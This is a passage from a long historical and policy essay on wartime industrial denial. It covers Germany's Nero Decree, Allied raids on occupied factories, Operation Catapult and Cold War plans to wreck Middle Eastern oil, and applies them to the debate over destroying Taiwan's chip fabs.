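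By 1943 the Germans were short of troops. An officer named von Schell drew up a plan for a rapid attack on Sweden in case the Allies landed in Scandinavia, but his reserves went to other fronts. In December his superior in Norway concluded that an invasion with the two remaining divisions would stall. Sweden then agreed, under Allied pressure, to cut its ore exports for 1944 from 10 million tons to 7 million. Germany protested but accepted the cut because it was still getting the low-phosphorus ore.

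### Hitler's order of 19 March 1945

By mid-March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine and the Red Army had reached the Oder, east of Berlin. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy could use to continue the war, immediately or in the foreseeable future. People later called this the Nero Decree, after the emperor whom legend blames for burning Rome. The armed forces were to destroy military and transport targets, and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional chiefs, were to destroy industry. The order invalidated all contrary instructions.

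The order also rejected the policy that Speer, as armaments minister, had followed since 1944. Under that policy, managers "paralysed" a threatened plant by removing some essential parts, so that it could restart if German troops came back. Speer had won Hitler's agreement by taking him at his word that Germany would recover the lost territory. The new order called it a mistake to expect to use paralysed plants again, because a retreating enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth.

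Speer protested, and on 30 March Hitler signed a second order on how to carry out the first. It kept the aim of denying industry to the enemy but required factories to keep producing until the last possible moment, even if they might then be captured intact. For most plants, paralysis would be enough. Speer, the main opponent of the first order, would decide which especially important plants to destroy completely, and his ministry's staff would do the work.

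Speer later described touring the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, and arranging with industrialists to hide explosives in the mines and arm plant guards against demolition squads. Army commanders kept blowing up bridges, which slowed the Allied advance, but mostly had little interest in wrecking factories.

Defying the order could be fatal. On 28 April, in the Bavarian mining town of Penzberg, Hans Rummer, a former Social Democratic mayor, led a group that stopped the demolition of the coal mine and took over the town hall. German soldiers and Nazi irregulars killed sixteen people there that day and night, two days before American troops arrived.

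Speer's own role is harder to judge. The Nuremberg tribunal counted his resistance to the demolitions in his favour and sentenced him to twenty years in prison, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate it. He is also the source of the best-known explanation of the order, that Hitler thought the German people had proved too weak to deserve survival. In 2003 the historian Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a memorandum Speer wrote on 18 March, the day before the order. In it, Speer called for drastic measures to hold the Rhine and the Oder for a few more weeks, in the hope of winning the enemy's respect. This is hard to reconcile with his portrayal of himself as trying to spare Germans further suffering.

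The two orders survive, and Speer almost certainly worked to soften the first. But historians now give much less weight to his claim to have saved German industry. Ian Kershaw's *The End* (2011) describes many officials, officers and managers who had their own reasons to ignore Hitler. The Germans also had little time to carry out the order in the Ruhr, which the Americans surrounded on 1 April.

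### Why people refuse, and when they comply

Managers in the Ruhr expected to need their plants after the defeat, and miners expected to need their jobs. They could also see that destroying the plants and mines would achieve nothing, since the Allies were about to win without needing German factories, whereas blowing up a bridge might give a retreating unit another day.

Governments can reason the same way. Early in the Second World War, Britain wanted to dismantle Romania's oil industry to keep the oil from Germany, and offered to pay for the damage. Romania refused, according to Dahlquist's *Oil and Iron* (2024). It had borne most of the cost of the 1916 demolition despite a similar promise, so it probably didn't find the new offer very persuasive.

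People destroy industry more readily when they won't have to live with the result. German troops flooded mines in eastern Ukraine in 1943 and burned most of Norway's northernmost county in 1944, but months later Germans spared their own industry in the Ruhr. In Romania in 1916, a British officer pushed the destruction through despite local reluctance, and at Palembang in 1942, soldiers rather than the oil companies did the demolition.

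Preparation helps because crews need explosives, training and clear orders before the enemy arrives. But it also gives owners time to object, as the Dutch oil companies did when they persuaded the army to plan only limited damage. People find it easier to sacrifice their industry if they hope to return, but this also encourages them to choose damage they can undo. Speer appealed to that hope when he argued for disabling industry temporarily instead of destroying it.

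Most of TSMC's staff would probably expect to go on living in Taiwan after a conquest, much like the miners of the Ruhr. The plan to evacuate skilled workers might change this for some, since engineers with a seat on a plane would have less to lose by wrecking a fab. Unlike Germany in 1945, Taiwan would also face the choice at the start of a war, when people might still expect to win or be rescued. That could make them more willing to sacrifice the fabs, or more anxious to keep them for afterwards. The German case doesn't show which is more likely. But even a regime that killed people for disobedience could not rely on an order to destroy industry being obeyed, and a democracy has fewer ways to enforce one.

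### Would the threat change Beijing's decision?

Suppose G is what Beijing expects to gain by invading rather than waiting, after subtracting every cost except the loss of the fabs. D is the extra harm to China if Taiwan destroys them, and q is the probability, in Beijing's view, that Taiwan would really do it. The threat changes the decision only if

q × D > G

If Beijing thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Taiwan would destroy its chip factories, the threat deters an attack only if the harm is more than four times the gain. Doubts about whether people would obey lower that probability. Other critics argue that the harm is small or the gain is too large.

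Eric Chan, of the US Air Force, argued in a reply to "Broken Nest" that losing the chip industry would harm China little compared with the war itself. Roger Cliff agreed in *Broken Nest - China and Taiwan (Part 2)* (2022), a US Army War College podcast, pointing out that China would probably lose its exports to the United States and Japan, worth more than $600 billion a year.

If the Council on Foreign Relations is right that captured fabs would stop working without American support, China would lose the chips even if nobody destroyed the fabs. D would then include only the added harm of wrecking the plants rather than leaving them idle. That harm could still be large if China might otherwise have restarted the plants within a few years, but it's much less than the whole value of the industry.

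On the size of G, the Council argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. Cliff thinks the value of unification to China's leaders is almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders cannot calculate how much they would sacrifice for it. He expects they would sacrifice almost anything if they feared losing Taiwan permanently.

Turton goes further and says that scorched earth never deters invaders. He notes that Japan attacked the Dutch East Indies knowing that the Dutch would wreck the oil fields. But Japan was desperate for oil, and a threat that prevents an invasion leaves little evidence that it did so. His examples show only that such threats can fail.

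McKinney and Harris anticipate the objection that Beijing would ignore the costs. They can't rule it out, but they think policy should not assume that China's leaders are irrational. Those leaders also want economic growth and stability at home, and have set modernisation goals for 2035 and 2049 that a ruined economy would put out of reach. In 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan even if the United States handed it over, because it was "not wantable". McKinney and Harris hope to make it unwantable again. Their proposed reassurances, which are meant to keep Beijing from fearing that it will lose Taiwan for good, partly answer Cliff, though he objects that most of them are already American policy.

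Cliff still thinks the proposal should be taken seriously, because anything that makes an attack worse for China can only help to deter it. The Council disagrees, because talk of destroying TSMC gives Beijing useful propaganda. In February 2023 Chinese state media accounts began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase the next month. The Council fears that such talk will persuade Taiwanese people that Washington sees them as pawns, and make them less willing to resist.

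"Broken Nest" appeared before that campaign and only partly answers it. The paper proposes that Taiwan help plan and announce the threat, which would make it look less like an American scheme. It acknowledges that the Taiwanese would find the idea unappealing, but argues that losing the chip industry would harm them far less than a war between the United States and China around their island. That is probably true, but the comparison helps only if the United States stays out of the war, because if it fights anyway, Taiwan could suffer both the war and the loss of its chip industry.

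The threat to destroy the fabs may also be weakening. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) judge that China is likely to invade Taiwan within ten years, with a probability near the top of a 51–80% range. One of their reasons is that China is being cut off from the global chip supply chain while the United States builds more fabs at home. Germany kept receiving Swedish ore as long as it left Sweden alone, but the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it stands to lose if Taiwan destroys the fabs.

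## When have states attacked, or planned to destroy, a friendly country's industry?

If a country's people won't destroy an industry that is about to fall to an enemy, its allies may. During the Second World War, Britain bombed factories in the occupied Netherlands and France, and fired on the French fleet to keep it from Germany. From 1949 the United States and Britain planned to wreck the Middle East's oil industry if the Soviet Union invaded, apparently without telling the governments there. The factory raids deprived Germany of weeks or months of output and killed hundreds of civilians. The oil plans stalled because the largest company involved wanted its host government's consent, which the US government was afraid to request.

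### The Philips works at Eindhoven

The Dutch company Philips made radio valves at Eindhoven, in the southern Netherlands. Valves are glass tubes that control or amplify electric signals, and every radio and radar set of the time depended on them, much as electronics now depend on chips. British planners believed that Eindhoven supplied about a third of Germany's valves. They wanted to attack by day and at very low level because night bombers could rarely hit a particular factory in a town centre.

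The planners chose a Sunday, 6 December 1942, when few people would be at work. History of War's *Operation Oyster*, a review of a book on the raid, explains that the 93 bombers were of three types, each of which needed its own departure time and route for them all to arrive at about the same time. American bombers made diversionary raids elsewhere. The attack came in three waves and lasted no more than fifteen minutes, according to Philips' *The tragic Saint Nicholas Day of 1942*. Bombs hit all the main radio factories at one of the two sites, and a plastics factory burned out.

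Fourteen bombers, or 15%, failed to return, and *Chronology of World War II* adds three that crashed on the way home. Memorial Flight Club's *Operation Oyster* counts another 53 damaged. German fighters caused little of this loss and damage, because they found it hard to attack aircraft flying so low. But at least 31 bombers hit birds, and some hit trees. At a loss rate of 15%, four such raids would have destroyed almost half the force.

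Bombing on a Sunday protected the factory workers more than the people living nearby. Bombs that missed the factories killed 138 people and damaged a hospital, according to Anne Frank House's *Bombing the Philips factories in Eindhoven*. The *Chronology* lists 148 Dutch people and seven German soldiers killed.

Pen & Sword's description of the same book, *Operation Oyster*, says Germany lost about six months of production because of the raid. That is probably too high. The Memorial Flight Club gives six months as the time it took to restore production. If the raid stopped all output and production then rose steadily back to normal over six months, the loss was three months of normal output. The start of the six months is also unclear, because ten Mosquitoes bombed the works again on 30 March 1943.

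The Dutch made the repairs at Eindhoven as slowly as they could because they wanted their occupier to lose, whereas the repair crews at Schweinfurt worked for a government that badly needed the bearings. The same bombs may therefore have done more lasting harm in an occupied country than they would have in Germany.

### Renault and Peugeot

Nine months earlier, on the night of 3–4 March 1942, more than 200 British bombers had attacked the Renault works at Boulogne-Billancourt, on the edge of Paris. Renault was making an estimated 18,000 lorries a year for the German forces. The bombs killed 367 French people, more than any British raid had yet killed in a German city. The works stopped for about four weeks. A post-war American estimate put the loss at almost 2,300 lorries, or about a month and a half of production. American bombers attacked the works again in 1943.

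A raid on the Peugeot works at Sochaux, near the Swiss border, went much worse. On the night of 15–16 July 1943, the aircraft marking the target dropped their flares several hundred metres beyond the factory, so most of the bombs fell on the town. They killed more than 120 people, and the factory carried on almost as normal.

Harry Rée was a British agent in the area, working for the Special Operations Executive, which organised sabotage in occupied Europe. He approached Rodolphe Peugeot, a member of the owning family, with a way to avoid another raid. If Peugeot helped saboteurs damage the plant from inside, Rée would ask London to keep the bombers away. Peugeot wanted proof that Rée could speak for London, so Rée had the BBC broadcast an agreed phrase. In November 1943 workers blew up transformers and other important machinery. They wrecked more equipment over the following months, and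 the bombers did not return.

Peugeot had little choice but to consent, since the alternative was more bombing. The tyre maker Michelin turned down a similar proposal for its works at Clermont-Ferrand, and the British bombed the works in March 1944. But the arrangement at Sochaux also benefited both sides. The saboteurs knew which machines mattered, so they could do more damage than the bombers without killing people who lived nearby, and most of the factory survived for its owners to use after the war.

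Peugeot's cooperation also depended on the plant already being in enemy hands. He could see German officers in his factory and bomb damage in the town. A company asked to prepare for an invasion that may never happen has much less reason to cooperate.

### The French fleet

When France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940, its navy was still largely intact. The terms required France to disarm most of the ships under German or Italian supervision. Admiral François Darlan, the head of the navy, had promised Britain that Germany would never get them. Churchill's government doubted that he could keep the promise, and on 3 July it launched Operation Catapult to seize, disarm or destroy the French ships within its reach.

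At Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, a British squadron told the French admiral, Marcel Gensoul, that he could join the British, sail to a British port with reduced crews, take his ships to the French West Indies and disarm them there, or sink them himself within six hours. Talks that day failed, and the British opened fire, killing almost 1,300 French sailors. They sank only one battleship, although Kumar writes that the Royal Navy sank the fleet in the port. Two other battleships survived with heavy damage, and a fourth, the *Strasbourg*, escaped to Toulon.

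In Alexandria, Egypt, the British and French admirals reached an agreement. The French emptied their fuel tanks and removed essential parts of their guns, and nobody died.

Kumar says many people are considering Catapult as a model for what to do about TSMC if China invades Taiwan. He adds that a US Army journal has advocated bombing the company's plants. He may mean "Broken Nest", but that paper proposes that Taiwan destroy its own fabs.

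The comparison with Mers-el-Kébir is weak mainly because ships can move and fabs cannot. Gensoul had several ways to keep his fleet from Germany without losing it, such as sailing it to Martinique, and Britain could say that it had used force only after he declined them all. If Taiwan's allies wanted to keep its fabs from China, they could ask Taiwan only to disable or destroy them. Alexandria is a closer parallel, because the French ships there stayed where they were but could not fight. Kumar mentions reports from 2024 that ASML can deactivate its EUV machines remotely, which would similarly leave them in place but unusable.

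France had also stopped fighting before the British attacked, whereas Taiwan would probably still be defending itself when its allies had to decide whether to bomb the fabs. Britain did not need the French battleships, but the countries that might bomb TSMC's fabs are among the company's main customers.

In November 1942 German troops tried to seize the ships at Toulon, and the French crews sank dozens of them, including the *Strasbourg*, so Darlan's promise held. That doesn't prove that Catapult was a mistake, because Britain faced invasion in 1940 and could not risk Germany getting the ships. But Britain had killed French sailors in Algeria to prevent something that the French navy later prevented by itself. Crews can sink a warship in a few hours and still have homes and jobs to go back to, so the sailors at Toulon gave up less than the miners of the Ruhr would have by destroying their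 mines in 1945.

### A secret plan for Middle Eastern oil

In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the Allies could not hold the Middle East's oil against a determined Soviet attack. That August, the National Security Council staff paper *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) proposed destroying the plants and plugging the wells before the Soviets arrived. It admitted that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its natural resources without its consent.

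President Truman approved a revised policy, NSC 26/2, in January 1949. The policy, set out in the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), allowed demolition only as a last resort and called for the oil companies to store explosives in the fields in amounts that would "not arouse suspicion". It also called for a study of radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material to make an area uninhabitable. Officials later rejected these weapons as impractical in the desert, according to *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (Everly and Crumpley, 1996), the newspaper report that first disclosed the policy.

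The planners needed the oil companies because only their staff knew the plants well enough. In Saudi Arabia the company was Aramco, which then belonged to four American companies. *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan to Keep Soviet Hands Off Middle Eastern Oil* (Everly, 2016) uses British archives to reconstruct Aramco's part. Aramco and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) earmarked 645 employees for the work, but only 45 senior people knew the whole plan. Five CIA agents worked undercover in the company and reported on the plan's progress.

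The plan for Saudi Arabia was to destroy fuel stocks and the refinery parts that the Soviets would find hardest to replace. This was meant to shut the refinery for six to twelve months but leave much of it intact, so that Aramco could restart it once the Soviets had gone. The plan resembled the "paralysis" that Speer had preferred to outright destruction.

British planners, who were responsible for Iran and Iraq, wanted total destruction because they expected retreating Soviet troops to wreck whatever was left. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), which includes the minutes of talks in London the previous September, records this disagreement. George Weber, a junior member of the Council's staff, later made the British argument in Washington.

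### Plug the wells or wreck the refineries?

Wrecking the refineries, pipelines and ports would have kept the Soviets from using the oil even if the wells still worked. The 1948 staff paper proposed plugging the wells because Soviet troops might set them on fire if the Allies later forced them to retreat. Iraqi troops did this in Kuwait in 1991. A concrete plug would ruin a well permanently but keep the oil underground for new wells to reach.

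The two jobs took very different amounts of time:

| Job | Planners' estimate |
|---|---|
| Surface plants in general (1948) | a few hours, with staff and explosives in place |
| Surface plants in Iraq, using British troops (1952) | 6 hours for the most vital parts, 24 hours for the rest |
| Aramco's surface plants (1952) | 48 hours, half of it for briefing staff |
| Bahrain's surface plants (1952) | 24 to 48 hours with 100 men |
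| Plugging the wells (1948) | 30 to 60 days |

The British gave up on plugging wells in Iraq because they expected to have about a day to do it, and they thought the Soviets could bring rigs from Iran and quickly drill new wells. The Dutch East Indies and Maikop had shown that recovery depended on having rigs. Japan had them in the Indies and restored production, which Germany, without rigs, failed to do at Maikop.

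American officials, by contrast, moved toward preserving the region's oil, because the West was buying more and more of it. By December 1953, a draft policy in the National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953) concluded that the Soviet Union probably could not use Middle Eastern oil for operations elsewhere. The draft therefore put less weight on denying the Soviets the oil for general use than on preserving it for the West and keeping fuel from Soviet troops in the region. President Eisenhower approved a similar policy in 1954, but nobody had found a way to plug the wells fast enough.

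Plugging the wells had one political advantage over putting explosives under a refinery. If word got out, the companies could tell their hosts that they were protecting the country's reserves.

### What the oil companies wanted

Companies that had been eager in 1948 became cautious as their business grew. By 1952 Aramco was producing more than twice as much oil as when it first agreed to help, and it depended on a concession that the Saudi government could revoke. Early that year it said it would plan no more surface demolition in Saudi Arabia unless the Saudis knew and agreed. According to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), Aramco thought the planning and explosives training had gone so far that a leak was likely. By then it was also in delicate negotiations with the Saudis over money.

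In July 1952 Aramco asked the US government to remove the explosives. American officials decided that moving them would be riskier than leaving them, and did not reply. A year later the State Department could no longer assume that the plans were up to date or that Aramco still had a trained team.

None of the four companies working with the Americans would accept responsibility for the demolition. They believed they had no right to order employees to do such dangerous work, so officials planned to ask for volunteers when war came. The volunteers would act as individuals under government orders, which would let the companies say they had not destroyed anything themselves. The British planned to give their volunteers in Iraq temporary military commissions. Everly writes that Aramco and American officials had hoped military status would save captured employees from execution as saboteurs.

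The companies also wanted to know who would pay. One wanted its property "requisitioned for destruction", a phrase with a precedent from the wartime Philippines. The companies thought orders from a military commander would strengthen their claims. The 1948 staff paper had said only that justice would require the United States to consider compensation. British officials said they could settle the question only after the war. According to Everly, they refused to give the companies letters in advance because the letters might support compensation claims. The companies had good reason to want a written promise, because Standard Oil of New Jersey, a part-owner of Aramco, had already spent years pursuing Britain over its Romanian losses from 1916.

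The two governments also argued about money. American officials first suggested in 1952 that Britain take over the planning in the Persian Gulf. Minutes of the British Chiefs of Staff Committee from 1956 record that Britain would not do so until it had agreed with the Americans on financial and other responsibilities.

### Abadan and the nuclear option

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, ran the world's largest refinery at Abadan in Iran. Its chairman, Sir William Fraser, withdrew from the scheme in late 1950 because he feared that Iran would expel the company if it found out. In December a Tehran newspaper reported rumours of a British plan to destroy the country's oil industry, and a company executive told the Foreign Office that the article was "far too near the truth". Fraser later agreed to help on strict conditions. The British hid his agreement from the Americans because they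 feared that American oil companies might use it against him.

Iran nationalised the company's property in the spring of 1951, and British staff later withdrew from Abadan. The British thought ground demolition would be too dangerous without them, which left bombing. In 1952 the British warned the Americans that an air attack on Abadan would almost certainly cause "widespread loss of life", and that Iran might be neutral when the time came to decide. Britain asked the United States to accept joint responsibility for the effects. The State Department answered that no formal agreement was necessary yet, since all the Allies would share responsibility in a war.

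British planners also remembered how hard German refineries had been to disable with ordinary bombs. The National Interest's *America and Britain Once Planned to Nuke the Middle East's Oil Fields* reports that a 1955 study for the British Chiefs of Staff called nuclear bombardment the "most complete method" of destroying oil installations. Everly found that ministers had allowed the Chiefs to ask for American nuclear weapons for use on Iran, and that the British and Americans discussed this in London in early 1956. They put off a decision until George Prussing, the CIA's expert on the oil plans, had visited Iran.

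Prussing concluded that demolition on the ground was still possible because a 1953 coup had brought in a friendlier Iranian government and American oil companies now had staff in the country. By the summer of 1956 the Chiefs of Staff thought it increasingly likely that these staff could carry out the demolition, without any need for nuclear bombing. The British had considered nuclear bombing seriously enough to raise it with the United States, but neither government adopted it.

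### What the host governments knew

The two governments had a practical reason for secrecy. They were about to ask Middle Eastern countries to join them in defending the region while they were preparing for those countries to fall. The British paper for the 1952 talks said that Arab governments would not cooperate if they knew about these preparations. A State Department analysis had already pointed out in November 1950 that "the peoples we plan to abandon in war" were the same people the United States would have to work with afterwards.

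But secrecy could also have stopped the plans from working. The Iraq Petroleum Company told the British that in the Second World War, troops and company staff had completed some of its planned demolition work early and put off the rest until the enemy was close. By then the Iraqi authorities had placed guards on the installations and were watching the British staff. An ally that waits may therefore be blocked by the host's own soldiers. The host's consent would have removed that obstacle, but the ally could still have acted too early and destroyed an industry that the enemy would never have captured.

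By December 1953 the draft policy acknowledged that Aramco would not cooperate in Saudi Arabia without the Saudi government's agreement. It directed the Secretary of State to seek that agreement where appropriate, and called for relying on military force if war came first. There is no sign that anyone sought the agreement. Aramco may have resumed some of the work anyway. William Chandler, an executive of Aramco's pipeline company, told Everly in an interview that supervisors there trained with explosives after 1954 and kept them in footlockers under their beds.

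Eisenhower ended the oil companies' role in the plan in 1957. The National Security Council's new policy, *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), limited destruction to "direct military action" and called for cooperation with local governments on plugging wells, the part of the plan they were most likely to accept. Nobody has found evidence that any government agreed to it, and the last known document is a 1963 White House enquiry about whether the policy still applied.

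The National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option* concludes that the region's governments apparently never learned of the plans, though Parker Hart, the American consul general who first oversaw the preparations in Saudi Arabia, suspected that someone had told the Saudis.

Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016) argues that the planners thought they were protecting the Gulf states, as well as the West, from the Soviet Union, so they probably did not see themselves as betraying anyone. The historian Ervand Abrahamian told IranWire that the Soviets had shown little interest in the region since 1921 as long as Iran had no Western bases. If he is right, the main danger to the oil fields in those years may have been that the plans would leak. The companies could then have lost their concessions,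 and the West its allies in the region, even without a Soviet invasion.

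## What have conquerors gained from captured factories and engineers?

The Western planners who prepared to wreck Middle Eastern oil plants feared that the Soviet Union would use captured industry. A few years earlier, the Soviet Union had captured eastern Germany's industry and taken much of it home, with mixed results. Twentieth-century conquerors gained most when they left factories running under their existing managers and took a share of the output, as Germany did in Western Europe from 1940. Moving machines, documents and engineers to another country took longer, and it worked best when the captor's own engineers could almost have done the work without them.

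### Liberman's case that conquest pays

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that ruthless conquerors can repress strikes, sabotage and slow work, and compel a defeated industrial society to collaborate. Many political scientists had assumed that such resistance would make a modern industrial country a poor prize. He studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire up to 1945, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. The First World War occupation of Belgium and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation yielded poor returns, which he attributed to the occupiers not being ruthless enough.

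Nazi rule in Western Europe supports him best. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France for the costs of its own occupation, at far more than the real cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give these figures:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
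| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss much of the black market. Adjusted for inflation, the payments still add up to 111% of France's 1939 GDP. Occhino and colleagues report Liberman's finding that France supplied about half of the income Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, and that the rates were higher in the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway than in France.

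Liberman estimated that a conquered country is worth about half as much to its conqueror as a committed ally. The comparison depends on a ratio:

relative value of a conquered economy = share of its income extracted ÷ share of income the conqueror mobilises at home

If a conqueror puts 60% of its own income into a war and extracts 30% of the conquered country's, a franc earned in the conquered country adds half as much to the war effort as a franc earned at home.

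At first, the Germans received francs from occupied France faster than they could spend them. They later bought French goods on a huge scale, at an exchange rate that made them very cheap. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials.

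The owners, engineers and workers of French factories stayed, and Germany placed orders with them, so it didn't have to learn how to run the factories itself. It had more trouble replacing the imports those factories had used. Liberman blamed the fall in output under occupation on shortages of raw materials rather than resistance, so these shortages limited what Germany could extract even in his best case.

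Liberman also deliberately left some large costs out of his accounts, including the cost of the war itself and of sanctions by outside states. In his Times Higher Education review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev called the resulting profits "profoundly misleading". Liberman accepted that the reactions of other powers make most conquest unprofitable. The omission is especially serious for an industry that depends on foreign parts and materials, because a refusal to supply the captured plants would count as a sanction.

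### Brooks's reply

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's cases are typical, though he agrees that nobody can assume occupied people will resist. An occupation enters the sample only if the conqueror won and then held the territory firmly enough to start exploiting it. Countries that fight hard are less likely to reach that point, and they would probably also be harder to exploit. France fell in six weeks and then largely collaborated. Brooks suspects that Britain would have resisted occupation much more, though nobody knows.

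The Soviet case is Liberman's only one from after the Second World War, and Brooks considers it his weakest. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that put the subsidy to the Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that those countries' military spending was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies cost. Brooks replied that several of their armies were weak and of doubtful loyalty.

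Brooks then argues that a conqueror would gain less from an advanced economy than in the past, even if nobody resisted. He has evidence that production had changed by the 1990s, but he deduces the consequences for a conqueror, because nobody had conquered such an economy.

| Change in production | Evidence that it happened | Deduction about conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Firms spread production across countries | By 1989, trade within multinational firms made up about a third of US exports and over 40% of imports | A conqueror gets only part of the production chain and must build or buy the rest |
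| Firms develop technology with foreign partners | New agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87 | A conqueror gets only part of a technology, and the partners leave |
| Work depends more on skill | Studies of manufacturing describe workers with specialised training in their own firms | Machines lose much of their use without those workers |

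Brooks adds that an occupier would find skilled workers hard to supervise, because a guard can see whether a miner is digging but can't tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or pretending to. He gives less weight to the chance that skilled people would flee, since a conqueror who moved fast could close the borders. He says none of these arguments is decisive alone, and there are too few cases for a strong test.

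A conqueror could sell captured components abroad, though Brooks expects foreign customers to switch to other suppliers. He accepts that the conqueror could charge a high price for as long as those customers had no other supplier, and this concession matters for chokepoint industries.

### Dismantling eastern Germany

The case of defeated Germany partly tests Brooks's claim about skilled workers, because the victors separated machines, papers and people in several different ways. It provides little evidence about international production, since German firms in 1945 still got most of their parts from within the country.

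The Soviet Union had lost much of its industry in the war and took German machinery as reparations. By 1948 it had removed roughly a third of the industrial capacity of its occupation zone. Norman Naimark's history *The Russians in Germany* (1995) describes how Soviet ministries competed for the same plants and how machines rusted beside railway lines.

The Soviets had wasted less when they evacuated their own factories in 1941, partly because engineers often travelled with their machines. The crews who stripped German plants had reason to work fast, before another ministry arrived or the policy changed, and little reason to care what happened to the machines afterwards. German workers also had no wish to help.

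In the summer of 1946, the Soviet authorities turned about 200 large plants into Soviet-owned companies that stayed in Germany and produced for Soviet use. They had evidently decided that many factories were worth more where they stood, with their own staff and suppliers. This approach was much closer to how Germany had exploited France.

### Taking the engineers and the papers

Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers woke German specialists at home and told them they would be working in the Soviet Union. Trains took about 2,500 of them there, along with some 4,000 relatives. Many had been developing aircraft, rockets and other weapons for the Soviets in Germany, where the occupying powers had agreed to ban such work. Most came home in the early 1950s.

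The United States recruited about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists between 1945 and the late 1950s through a programme called Paperclip. They worked under contract, and many became American citizens. Some had been committed Nazis, and some had helped run a rocket factory where thousands of prisoners died.

American and British teams also toured German factories and laboratories, copying reports, drawings and patents. Their governments then sold the findings cheaply to any firm that wanted them. The historian John Gimbel argued in *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990) that the knowledge taken may have been worth close to $10 billion, a figure the Soviet foreign minister had used in 1947. Douglas O'Reagan is more sceptical in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), because firms often could not use the papers without people who had done the work. Gimbel's figure is little more than an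 informed guess, since nobody recorded what the buyers gained.

### Rockets and jet engines

In 1945 the Americans took parts for about a hundred V-2s, the ballistic missiles Germany had fired at London and Antwerp, from an underground factory near Nordhausen in central Germany. They also took some 14 tons of documents. By early 1946 they had about 120 of the engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, and that April they launched a V-2 in New Mexico. They could do this quickly because they were assembling German parts, much as Soviet workers in Nizhny Tagil had built their first T-34s from parts brought from Kharkov.

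The Soviets reached Nordhausen in July 1945, after the Americans had left. They found the factory, leftover parts and many engineers, though few of the most senior ones. Soviet and German staff worked there together for more than a year to reconstruct the drawings and rebuild rockets. They launched a V-2 in the Soviet Union in October 1947.

Making the rocket from Soviet materials took longer. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer at Nordhausen, recalled in his memoir *Rockets and People* that the V-2 used 86 grades of steel and Soviet industry could match only 32. The Soviet copy, the R-1, flew successfully in October 1948 and entered service in 1950. By then the engineers had the drawings and had worked alongside Germans for years, so missing materials and poor manufacturing quality probably explain more of the delay than missing knowledge.

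Recruiting the best-known German rocket engineers did not guarantee the United States a lead over the Soviet Union. The Soviets kept their German specialists on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, gave them separate projects and sent them home by 1953. In 1957 a rocket of Soviet design launched the first satellite, ahead of Wernher von Braun's team in the United States. The United States had put little money into long-range missiles in the late 1940s, so its slower progress reflects its budgets more than the value of the engineers it had recruited.

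The Soviets captured finished German jet engines, as well as factories and designers. Two Soviet fighters with German engines flew in April 1946, but the engines wore out after a few dozen hours. The next big advance came from Rolls-Royce's newer Nene engines, some of which Britain agreed to sell to the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet engineers copied the Nene without help from its designers, and had to work out what alloy the turbine blades were made of. They could do this because they already had several years' experience of building jets. Their version powered the MiG-15, which was in mass production by 1949.

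The deported German designers contributed more slowly. They worked on a large turboprop, an engine in which a turbine drives a propeller. Its successor has powered Russia's Tu-95 bombers since the mid-1950s. France also got a design team from BMW, but no factory. The team's first engine, the Atar, ran in 1948, and later versions powered the Mirage fighters.

### Zeiss, one firm in two halves

Zeiss, in the Thuringian city of Jena, was among the world's leading makers of microscopes and other precision optics. American troops reached Jena in April 1945, but the Allies had already assigned Thuringia to the Soviet zone. Before the Americans withdrew, they took just over 120 managers and scientists west from Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott. The Zeiss staff built up a new company at Oberkochen, in Württemberg, according to the German patent office's history *In cooperation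 with science*.

The rifle maker Anschütz, based in Zella-Mehlis, also in Thuringia, was treated the same way as Zeiss. A member of the owning family, who was 15 at the time, recalled an American truck arriving and soldiers giving his household, the plant manager and the design engineer two hours to pack. The first Soviet soldiers arrived two days later, and the dismantling of the factory began the following March.

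The Soviets first used the Zeiss factory at Jena where it stood. The Evening Star's *Zeiss Optical Products* (1946) reports that in September 1946 the directors told an American reporter the Russians had taken about £6 million worth of products. Four Russian officers were in the room, so the directors may not have spoken freely. In October, Soviet soldiers deported many of the remaining specialists, and crews began removing most of the machinery.

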